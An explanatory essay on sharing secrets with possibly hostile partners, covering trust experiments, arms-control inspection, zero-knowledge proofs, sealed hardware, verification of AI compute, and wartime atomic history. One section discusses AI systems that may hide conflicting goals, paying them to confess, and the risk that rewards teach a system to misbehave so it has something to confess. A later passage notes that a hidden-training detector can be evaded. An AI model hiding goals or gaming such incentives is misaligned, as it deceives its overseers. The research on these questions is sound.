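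A clean record is therefore good evidence only if most hostile outsiders would already have misbehaved. Full access is better than limited access once the probability that the outsider means well, p, exceeds 0.84. If p starts at 0.6, a clean first period raises it that far only if fewer than about 28% of hostile outsiders would have waited. That might be true of ordinary opportunists, but probably not of a foreign intelligence service. An adversary that loses only 2% of the value by waiting a step would steal at once only if the stakes grew by no more than about 2% a step. At that rate, the stakes would take 117 steps to grow tenfold.

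Even so, a patient enemy has to do useful work while it waits, and the project keeps the benefit. The project can also avoid risking more than it could bear to lose. If it kept access limited in the second period too, each hostile outsider that had waited would do only 20 units of damage, and the total would be 32 instead of 9. It could also make waiting riskier by raising access at unpredictable times or planting attractive but worthless secrets, so that a spy could not tell when a real opportunity had come.

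*Starting small to communicate* (2020) models a situation close to the project's, in which one side shares information with another whose interests may secretly conflict with its own. If the possible conflict is large, the only arrangement that holds under the model's assumptions is one in which the stakes rise over time. The danger of a hostile recipient is therefore a reason to share less at first, though starting small does not remove the risk once the stakes are high.

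### When future business keeps people honest

Even a selfish outsider can have reason to behave well if it expects to keep working with the project. Suppose honest access is worth 10 a month to the outsider, and a betrayal would bring in 80 but end the relationship. If there is a 10% chance each month that the relationship will end anyway, honesty is worth 100 on average, so the outsider stays honest. If the chance is 20%, honesty is worth only 50, so the outsider betrays the project. An outsider whose contract is about to expire is therefore more dangerous than it was a year before, even if nothing else has changed.

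This protection makes it harder to learn whether the outsider means well. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* shows that when a state reliably rewards good behaviour and punishes bad behaviour, even hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. In the example, the outsider may have behaved perfectly for three years only because honesty was worth 100 to it and betrayal 80. If a breakthrough made the project's secrets worth 200 to the outsider, its record would be weak evidence that it would stay honest. The project would need to reconsider the arrangement whenever its secrets became much more valuable.

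### What people do in trust experiments

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game, mentioned earlier, in 1995. They gave each sender $10 and tripled whatever the sender passed to an anonymous stranger, who chose how much to return. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something, even though the two would never deal with each other again and a purely selfish stranger would return nothing. On average, senders passed on $5.16 and got back $4.66, so they nearly broke even.

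In 2011, Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined the results of 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed on about half of their money, and recipients returned about 37% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the money sent, the sender needs a third of the tripled amount back to break even, so trusting a stranger brought a small profit on average.

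Starting small also helps in the laboratory. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, had pairs of strangers play two rounds of a game in which each would earn more by keeping their tokens, but both would do better if each gave theirs to the other. The total at stake was fixed, and the players chose how to divide it between the rounds. Pairs earned the most when they saved about two thirds of it for the second round. Saving more than that leaves too little at stake in the first round for cooperation to prove much, and it increases the temptation to cheat in the second.

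Players gradually discovered this. In the first six games, 36% favoured a smaller first round, and in the last six, 54% did. In the second half of the sessions, pairs who chose a fairly even split earned about 19% more than pairs assigned the same split by a computer. Andreoni and colleagues think players treated a sensible proposal as a sign of good character. An outsider might likewise gain some trust if it proposes modest access itself, at least until hostile outsiders learn to do the same.

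However, small steps do not always help. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, let senders choose between several levels of trust over a long relationship, and compared this with a version in which they had to trust completely or not at all. In both theory and experiment, the two players sometimes earned less in total in the gradual version. If the partner was trustworthy all along, caution makes the pair miss the larger gains they could have had in the meantime.

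These games are good evidence that people respond to stakes and signals roughly as the theory predicts, and that many strangers will be honest when nobody can punish them. But a project can't use them to choose a value of p. A sender in the trust game can lose only the few dollars they send, while a project can lose much more than it stands to gain. Somebody may also apply to a secret project in order to steal from it, whereas nobody joins a university experiment to rob a particular stranger. The games also end within an hour or two, so they are a poor test of an enemy who can wait for years.

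### Signals between AI developers and between states

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It uses a scheme from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), which adds instalment costs and reducible costs to the categories of tying hands and sinking costs. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company agrees to regular inspections. Reducible costs are paid at the start but can shrink later, as when a company invests in making its models easier to understand and then finds them easier to repair.

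One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similar product. They saw this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up early sales to avoid speeding up a race. Anthropic did give up those sales, but a rival could not be sure why it had waited. A company might also delay a model because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because the product needs more work.

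Yoder argues that this kind of ambiguity is one reason states find it harder to show good intentions than readiness to fight. Another is that restraint towards one country can leave a state exposed to others. An AI developer that slowed down to reassure its closest rival would also fall behind everyone else, so even a sincere developer might refuse to slow down.

Public promises of restraint may also be less believable than public threats. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak at home, but voters who never liked a concession will not punish the leader for withdrawing it. Investors might similarly welcome a company's decision to drop a promise to slow down. The promise would be more believable if the company had given an outside party the power to penalize it for breaking its word.

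### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want developers to be able to make deals with AI systems whose goals may conflict with their own, for example by paying a system to reveal that it has been hiding something. The developer then has to show that it means well, and it has little evidence to offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that no law protects an AI system from fraud and that developers routinely test their models in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* therefore proposes that companies never lie about such deals, reserve a special phrase for statements that are always true, and compensate systems that are worse off for having helped them. Forethought's draft adds records of every use of the phrase, regular public reports and a promise to keep the weights of deployed models so that the company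 could pay what it owes later. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, researchers at Redwood and Anthropic have already tried a small deal, offering the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to its task along with a donation to causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated $4,000 as promised, but the money had no more effect than letting it take its objection to a member of Anthropic's staff. Keeping such promises could slowly build a reputation, though a system would have to learn of it through data that its developer had chosen. Rewards could also teach a system to misbehave so that it has something to confess.

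## How can an outsider check a claim without being handed the secret?

Signals and bonds give indirect evidence about what another party will do. Sometimes one side could settle a question directly by letting the other inspect something. For example, it could open its data centres to show that it has stopped training larger models. But the inspectors may also see much that they don't need to answer the question.

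### When no level of inspection is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem often stops states from agreeing to limit their weapons. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement can work.

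Suppose a developer promises a rival that it won't train larger models, and the rival inspects its data centres. The deal is worth 100 units, which they split equally. Breaking the promise would be worth 100 units to the developer if it went undetected and nothing if it were caught, so inspections need at least a 50% chance of detection to deter it. The rival could drop the deal and exploit what its inspectors saw, which would be worth 30 units plus 0.8 for each percentage point in the chance of detection. At 50%, that comes to 70 units, more than the 50 it gets from the deal. The rival would stick to the deal only if the chance of detection were 25% or less.

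Dividing the gains differently does not help here. If the developer got 80, inspections would need only a 20% chance of catching it, but the rival would get 20 from the deal and 46 from breaking it. If the developer got 20, the rival would get 80 from the deal and 94 from breaking it. A less revealing inspection would help. If each percentage point of detection gave the rival only 0.25 units of useful information, an equal split would work with any chance of detection between 50% and 80%.

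In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use except cheating. This is true no matter how tempting it is to cheat, and even if the inspections are imperfect.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so that fear may not have been its only reason. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses.

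The problem is worse when what inspectors need to see is close to other secrets. A country makes nuclear material in a few large plants, but it could assemble warheads at many military bases, so a ban on assembly would need more intrusive inspections. AI partly resembles both cases. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the machines inside hold the code and weights that a developer most wants to protect.

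### Sending someone else to look

A third party can inspect the project and tell a rival only the conclusion, such as whether the project has kept to an agreed limit, without showing the rival any code. The third party must be honest, understand what it sees and keep the information secure. The project still has to trust an outsider, but it can choose one with less to gain from the secret than the rival.

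A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. If a project's capability level is a whole number between 1 and 100, a rival can find it exactly with seven yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time. The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions in advance.

An intermediary may also have to speak in public, where its report helps both friends and enemies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI adviser that wants to help a defender but cannot stop an attacker from listening. Four situations, A to D, are equally likely, and only the adviser knows which is real. In A and B, a defender that knows the situation can win whatever the attacker does. In C and D, an attacker that knows the situation can win whatever the defender does. The table shows the defender's chance of winning if both sides choose at random when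 they lack the information they need.

| What the adviser announces | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The exact situation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A or B exactly, but only "C or D" otherwise | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Partial disclosure works here because the facts that help the defender are separate from those that help the attacker. Elsewhere, the same facts often help both. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, two players search for treasure that is in one of two places, and publicly announcing its location helps both equally.

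A well-meaning adviser can even do harm if it cannot commit to staying silent. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker that doesn't know which would launch a minor attack. If the adviser knows the defender is strong, it will want to say so, because this deters any attack. The attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak, just as outsiders could infer poor security scores from silence earlier, and it launches a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the adviser's presence lowers the defender's average result from 2 to −3.5. An intermediary should therefore commit in advance to what it will report, including when the project would like it to say more.

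### Keeping the secret in the room

A project can also let an outsider's own staff inspect sensitive material under conditions that make it hard to take anything away. They might read documents on the project's computers in a room where phones are banned, then stay off competing work for a year.

This protects material that is too large to memorise, such as billions of model weights, but not an idea that fits in one sentence. A year away from competing work helps only if the idea will be out of date by then, and the project has to rely on the outsider to enforce the separation because it cannot monitor what the researcher tells colleagues. Coe and Vaynman also point out that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources during their visits.

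### Selling the evidence in stages

In the joint venture described earlier, handing over know-how in parts limited what either side could gain by leaving. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) shows that releasing evidence in stages can also earn an honest seller more.

Suppose an investor would gain 100 by backing a method that works and lose 100 by backing one that doesn't, and thinks the two are equally likely. A conclusive test would save it from backing a bad method, so it would pay up to 50 for the test before seeing the result.

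Now suppose the seller first offers a weaker test, which all good methods and half of bad ones pass. The investor would pay up to 25 for this test. After a pass, the probability that the method works rises to two thirds, and a conclusive test is worth another 33. A seller with a good method passes both tests and collects 58 instead of 50. With many small tests, the total approaches 69. Sellers with bad methods collect less, because they tend to fail before the later payments.

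If the investor initially gave the method a one-in-three chance of working, the seller would have to provide the first test for free. Even if a pass raised that chance to one half, the investor would still gain nothing on average from backing the method, and so wouldn't pay for the test.

These prices hold only if the seller can charge the full value of each test. The tests must also show that the method works without showing how, which is difficult when a rival can learn what to try from a good result. The investor pays before each test, so it relies on the seller wanting the next payment, but no payment follows the last test. Making the last stage small limits how much the investor can lose.

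### Proving a claim without explaining it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston designed one for nuclear disarmament. An inspector needs to know that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the country that owns it does not want to reveal its design.

In one scheme for verifying warheads, the owner fires neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. The raw counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels out the picture of a genuine warhead.

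Suppose a genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one point and 700 at another. The owner loads the first detector with 700 and the second with 300, so both finish at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake lets through 500 at each point, the detectors finish at about 1,200 and 800, and the inspector can see that it doesn't match.

The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that make the fake look blank. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead known to be genuine. A set that hides the fake would make the reference warhead look wrong. A cheating owner therefore has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in one round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten independent rounds.

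The inspector must be sure the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps by choosing one at random from a deployed missile. Neither side can be allowed to rig the detectors, and the inspector must never learn the starting counts. Even then, the test shows only that the object matches the reference.

AI developers can apply the same idea mathematically. A developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which commits the developer to specific weights without revealing them, and later proves that this exact model produced a given answer. The proof shows only that the developer has not swapped the model for another one, not that the model is safe.

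Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, point out that a true proof can mislead a buyer who doesn't know what else to ask. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift might accept proof that a thing can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, then discover that it is an elephant. Just learning that a claim is true can also help a rival, as proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have done during the Second World War.

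### Inspecting an idea inside a sealed machine

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting software inspect the whole idea inside a trusted execution environment. This sealed hardware hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can certify which program is running.

The buyer and the seller each send a software agent into the sealed hardware. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a spending limit, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller at the same time. If either refuses, the hardware erases the session. In principle, this solves Arrow's paradox, because the buyer's agent can examine everything before the buyer pays, and the buyer cannot keep the idea without paying.

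Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller keeps it secret and gets 40. Inside the hardware, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and keeps 30.

The agents do not need to negotiate perfectly, because the budget limits overpayment and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, the budget lets the buyer tolerate payment errors 50% larger before it stops gaining on average. Valuing an idea is a more serious difficulty. To judge a new training method, the agents might have to run an expensive experiment inside the sealed hardware.

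The hardware can also fail to protect the secret, because attackers sometimes extract data from such devices and the companies that run them might be tempted to help. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between several providers, so that no single one can read it. This is safe only for secrets below a certain value, which depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to get caught and how large the penalty is. Above that value, the seller should reveal only part of the idea. The weights of a leading AI model might well be worth more than any penalty a hardware provider could pay.

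### Revealing only to a party that has bound itself

Sealed hardware protects a secret if a deal fails, but sometimes the danger is what the other side will do with information it legitimately receives. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers to divide the territory without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point.

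Suppose Country 1 would gain 10 units from a sneak attack on the right site and lose 15 from an attack on the wrong one. With even odds of guessing right, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. An inspection would reveal the right site, and Country 1 could then be certain of gaining 10. Country 2 therefore refuses to admit inspectors even if its army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and Country 2 fights if its army is strong.

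DiGiovanni and Clifton suppose that each country can hand its decisions to a program, and that each program can read the other before revealing anything. Country 2's program could open its bases only to a program that commits Country 1 to not attacking the weak point and to offering a fair division. If Country 1 submitted any other program, Country 2's program would reveal nothing and punish Country 1.

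They prove that arrangements of this kind can support any achievable outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under the harshest punishment the others could impose. These include efficient outcomes that are impossible in Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargaining problem. They become possible here because the programs can verify private information, so nobody needs an incentive to report it honestly.

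If two programs each wait for the other to cooperate, they could wait forever. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other and cooperates only if the other would. A cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation only slightly. If the probability of unconditional cooperation is 1% and nobody can earn more than 100 units, cheating gains at most about 2 units on average.

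The assumptions are demanding. The programs must actually control what each side does, and the two sides must agree on which outcome to aim for. They also need a trustworthy source of shared random numbers and a way to reveal their commitments without revealing their secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other. The box would delete its contents if any copy tried to send out information that another agent had refused to disclose.

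DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system meets these conditions. A project can still imitate part of the scheme with an ordinary contract that gives the outsider access only after they post a bond or accept penalties for particular kinds of misuse.

### What works on real AI systems

Sealed hardware is already useful for small evaluations. A company that sees an evaluator's questions could train its model to answer them, and an evaluator that receives the model could leak it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) cites a prototype that hides the questions from the company and the model from the evaluator, and reveals only the result. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a similar system for proprietary models, and notes that researchers have tested encrypted medical imaging models inside sealed hardware in Google's cloud.

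The largest models are much harder to test this way. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI hosted with the Center for AI Safety, reports that current sealed hardware is generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models. The weights of those models take up several terabytes. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone with physical access may be able to break in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that sealed hardware still needs research and development before a regulator could use it to verify, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit.

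Rival states may not have any chip that they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how the operator of a group of computers could prove without such a chip that it ran no undeclared work.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a chip manufacturer, but producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures where the overhead arises and finds that tests of specialised hardware for these proofs still fall short of real AI workloads.

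Running some of the work again and comparing the results often takes fewer resources. If an inspector repeats a random 1% of a model's answers and the developer has falsified 500 of them, the inspector has a 99.3% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. But the developer must have kept a complete record, and the inspector needs a secure place to repeat the work because this requires the model's weights. The same model can also give slightly different answers on different runs. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype at the workshop that deals with this variation.

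Inspectors could check how chips are being used, while learning less about the model, by measuring the electricity the chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a sensor clamped to the power supply of one advanced AI chip running a small language model. The system recorded the chip's current while it was idle or answering questions, then flagged activity that didn't match. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

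At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. The test also used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than leading models, and assumed that the operator could not touch the sensor. Its results depend on a recording of permitted work, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the system can later miss hidden training.

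*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation RAND, suggests a possible remedy, which Kimpson describes. Inspectors could make the recording on their own chips, where the operator cannot interfere. The recording would then have to match the behaviour of the operator's chips closely enough to be useful.

An international system would have to combine several of these methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one proposed scheme, they would install simple verification devices in existing data centres and build another, checked by all sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Checking AI in mobile weapons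 would be much harder, partly for political reasons.

Pressure to build such a system grew in July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. In a report responding to the letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. It recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

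Limits on research itself would be especially hard to check. A large training run needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, but researchers can develop a better algorithm through conversations and small experiments, which give an inspector much less to measure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) presents early proposals for checking such limits under an international agreement.

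## What happened when secret wartime projects let allies in and kept rivals out?

In the 1940s, governments with secret weapons projects had to rely on judgement when deciding whether to share their work with an ally or a rival, because they had no sealed hardware or zero-knowledge proofs. They often had very little time to decide.

### Giving away the magnetron

In the summer of 1940, Germany had just defeated France and was preparing to invade Britain. The British had recently developed the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful radio waves only about 10 centimetres long. Radar using such short waves could fit inside an aircraft and detect bombers at night or submarines on the surface. But as WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) explains, Britain lacked the industrial capacity to keep developing its new military projects.

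Henry Tizard, a scientist who had organised much of Britain's work on radar, proposed giving these secrets to the United States without first agreeing what Britain would get in return. The United States was still neutral, and many members of Congress wanted it to stay neutral. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, disliked the idea at first but later accepted it. In September a small team arrived in Washington with a magnetron and papers on jet engines, explosives and the possibility of an atomic bomb.

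At first, each side was wary of giving away too much. Then the Americans admitted that their work on 10-centimetre radar had stalled because they had no transmitter powerful enough. The British showed them the magnetron, which produced about 10 kilowatts, and the tension disappeared. In *Top Secret Exchange*, Zimmerman (1996) describes the Americans as overwhelmed by British generosity and says they responded with secrets of their own. They still refused to hand over their best bombsight. By the end of the war, American factories had made more than a million magnetrons.

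The gift was reasonable because Britain could do so little with the magnetron alone. Suppose the magnetron was worth 100 units to Britain if American factories made it and shared the results, 20 if Britain kept it secret, and 10 if the Americans took it and gave nothing back. With these invented figures, the gain from successful sharing (G) is 80 and the loss from betrayal (L) is 10, so the trust threshold is only 0.11. If Britain could have made plenty of magnetrons itself, secrecy might have been worth 80 and betrayal 70, which would have raised the threshold to 0.33. Keeping the secret was also less valuable because a German invasion could have given it to the enemy.

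Bargaining over a price would have taken time, and the Americans could not have known what the magnetron was worth until they saw it. Britain also wanted American goodwill and, ultimately, American entry into the war, and it could not make either one a term of a contract for radar parts.

American officers trusted the British well enough, but feared that if Britain fell, Germany would capture the secrets the United States had shared. An AI project can face the same danger when it shares secrets with a friendly company that might go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival.

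The gift worked, but the United States already had reasons to want Germany to lose. A project that gives a valuable method to a direct competitor cannot count on the same response.

### A promise that did not survive a change of government

The British delegation also visited the physicist Enrico Fermi in New York and told him of calculations suggesting that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Fermi was sceptical. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. Later that year President Roosevelt proposed working together, but the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly.

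By the end of 1942 the Americans were spending far more than the British and had overtaken them. In January 1943 American officials restricted the exchange to information that the recipient could use during the war. Britain had little chance of completing its own bomb plants in time, so this rule excluded much of what it wanted. The Americans suspected that Britain wanted commercial advantages after the war. They also worried that their secrets would reach the Soviet Union, which was an ally too. Turchetti describes how the three governments spent a long time negotiating treaties on pooling scientific information for the war.

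Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange of atomic information, and they signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their resources. Neither would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to tell another country about it. Britain had turned down an equal partnership two years earlier, when its position was much stronger. Now it also gave the United States a veto over British commercial and industrial uses of atomic energy after the war.

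In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Roosevelt died the following April. The US State Department's Office of the Historian notes that the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

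On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the exchange by barring officials from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the law, reportedly told Churchill years later that Congress would not have passed it if he and his colleagues had seen the agreement.

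Roosevelt could not bind Congress or his successors to his promise. Secrecy made this problem worse, because the legislators who broke the promise did not know he had made it. An AI company faces a similar problem if it gives a government sensitive material relying on an official's assurance, and a later legislature can order the material's release.

British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the new law. Several had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The United States agreed to resume the exchange in 1958, less than a year after Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design. By then Britain had more to offer, and Sputnik had made the Americans more eager for help.

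### The spy on the British team

Klaus Fuchs was among the British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He was a German communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain, and he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He reached the United States in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy.

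The Americans had relied on Britain to vet its own team. The British security service knew of reports that Fuchs was a communist but did not consider them serious enough to exclude him. No test of the British government's intentions would have exposed him, because the government had been deceived too.

Each additional person an ally sends adds to this risk. Suppose a project is certain that an ally means well, and each member of the ally's team has a 99% chance of being reliable. The chance that all of them are reliable is 95% for a team of 5, but only 82% for a team of 20.

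Historians disagree about how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that he and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway has suggested that without any intelligence, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two to three years later than it did. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, although by then its scientists had learned a great deal from building a copy of the American bomb.

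Others doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of spying. The pace of the Soviet programme depended heavily on how quickly it could obtain uranium and turn it into plutonium. If the plutonium would not have been ready before 1949, having the design in 1945 may have saved little time. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the programme from August 1945, distrusted the intelligence and used it partly to check his own scientists' work.

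Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, so keeping the British out would not have kept the design secret. Soviet scientists might have trusted Hall's information less, though, without Fuchs's to compare it with. Fuchs also passed on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that too little of that material was correct to be of much use.

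The British team also contributed crucial expertise to the Manhattan Project, so admitting it may have been the right decision despite Fuchs. His betrayal hurt Britain too. He confessed in January 1950, while the British and American governments were discussing closer atomic cooperation, and the scandal made it much less likely.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would remain close behind, so a developer that left safety work until just before it finished would have very little time to do it.

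### Whether to tell Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos after escaping from German-occupied Denmark and became worried about a postwar arms race. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his plan as short on detail. He wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how countries would check on each other or dispose of their weapons. As a first step, he proposed telling Stalin only that the project existed, not how to build a bomb.

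Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's proposal, as CERN Courier recounts. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly led Roosevelt to think that Bohr might be a security risk. At Hyde Park the two leaders decided against telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Some of Roosevelt's advisers also thought secrecy could not last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could cause an arms race. They suggested sharing the science while protecting manufacturing and military details. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush records telling Roosevelt that there should be full disclosure of almost all aspects of the work once the war ended or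 the bomb was used.

Stalin had known about the British research since September 1941, and by September 1943 Roosevelt knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have revealed little. It might also have been easier to agree on limits in 1944, when nobody had a bomb to give up and the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. By the time the Americans presented a plan in 1946, they had destroyed two Japanese cities and become used to being the only country with the weapon.

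A small chance of success can justify a disclosure that does so little harm. If telling Stalin did 5 units of harm and an agreement was worth 200, a chance of agreement above about 2.4% would justify telling him.

But telling Stalin about the bomb may have been more harmful than it looked. He had a modest atomic programme during the war and greatly expanded it only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Official confirmation from Roosevelt might have convinced him to expand it a year earlier. If that raised the harm to 50, the chance of an agreement would have to be above 20% for telling him to be worthwhile.

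Stalin probably would not have changed course. He already knew that his allies were hiding the project, so hearing about it late might have done little to improve his trust. His government also saw extensive foreign access to Soviet territory as a fundamental danger. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr understood how secretive the Soviet government was but thought this made early consultation essential.

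The Soviet government later tried to exploit Bohr's openness. In a November 1945 letter held by the Wilson Center (1945), Beria told Stalin that Bohr was a staunch supporter of international scientific exchange. Beria had therefore sent a group to Denmark to get information about the bomb from Bohr, under the pretext of looking for stolen scientific equipment. Bohr seems to have told them little that the Americans had not already published.

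Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, supported the release because he wanted to justify the project's expense and set limits on what people could discuss in public. He mistakenly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, where the secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

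Within a year of the 1944 refusal to tell Stalin about the bomb, the Americans had published much more than Bohr's first step required, without getting any promise in return. This makes the refusal harder to defend on grounds of secrecy. But telling him would probably not have prevented the arms race by itself, because the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had to agree on inspections.

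### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, proposed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. It would spread its facilities among several countries, so that no country could seize a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

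Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) calls it revolutionary. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
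| American bombs | Given up in later stages | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment for violations | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information before the United States gave up anything, so the Americans could have taken it and abandoned the process. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before it had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own.

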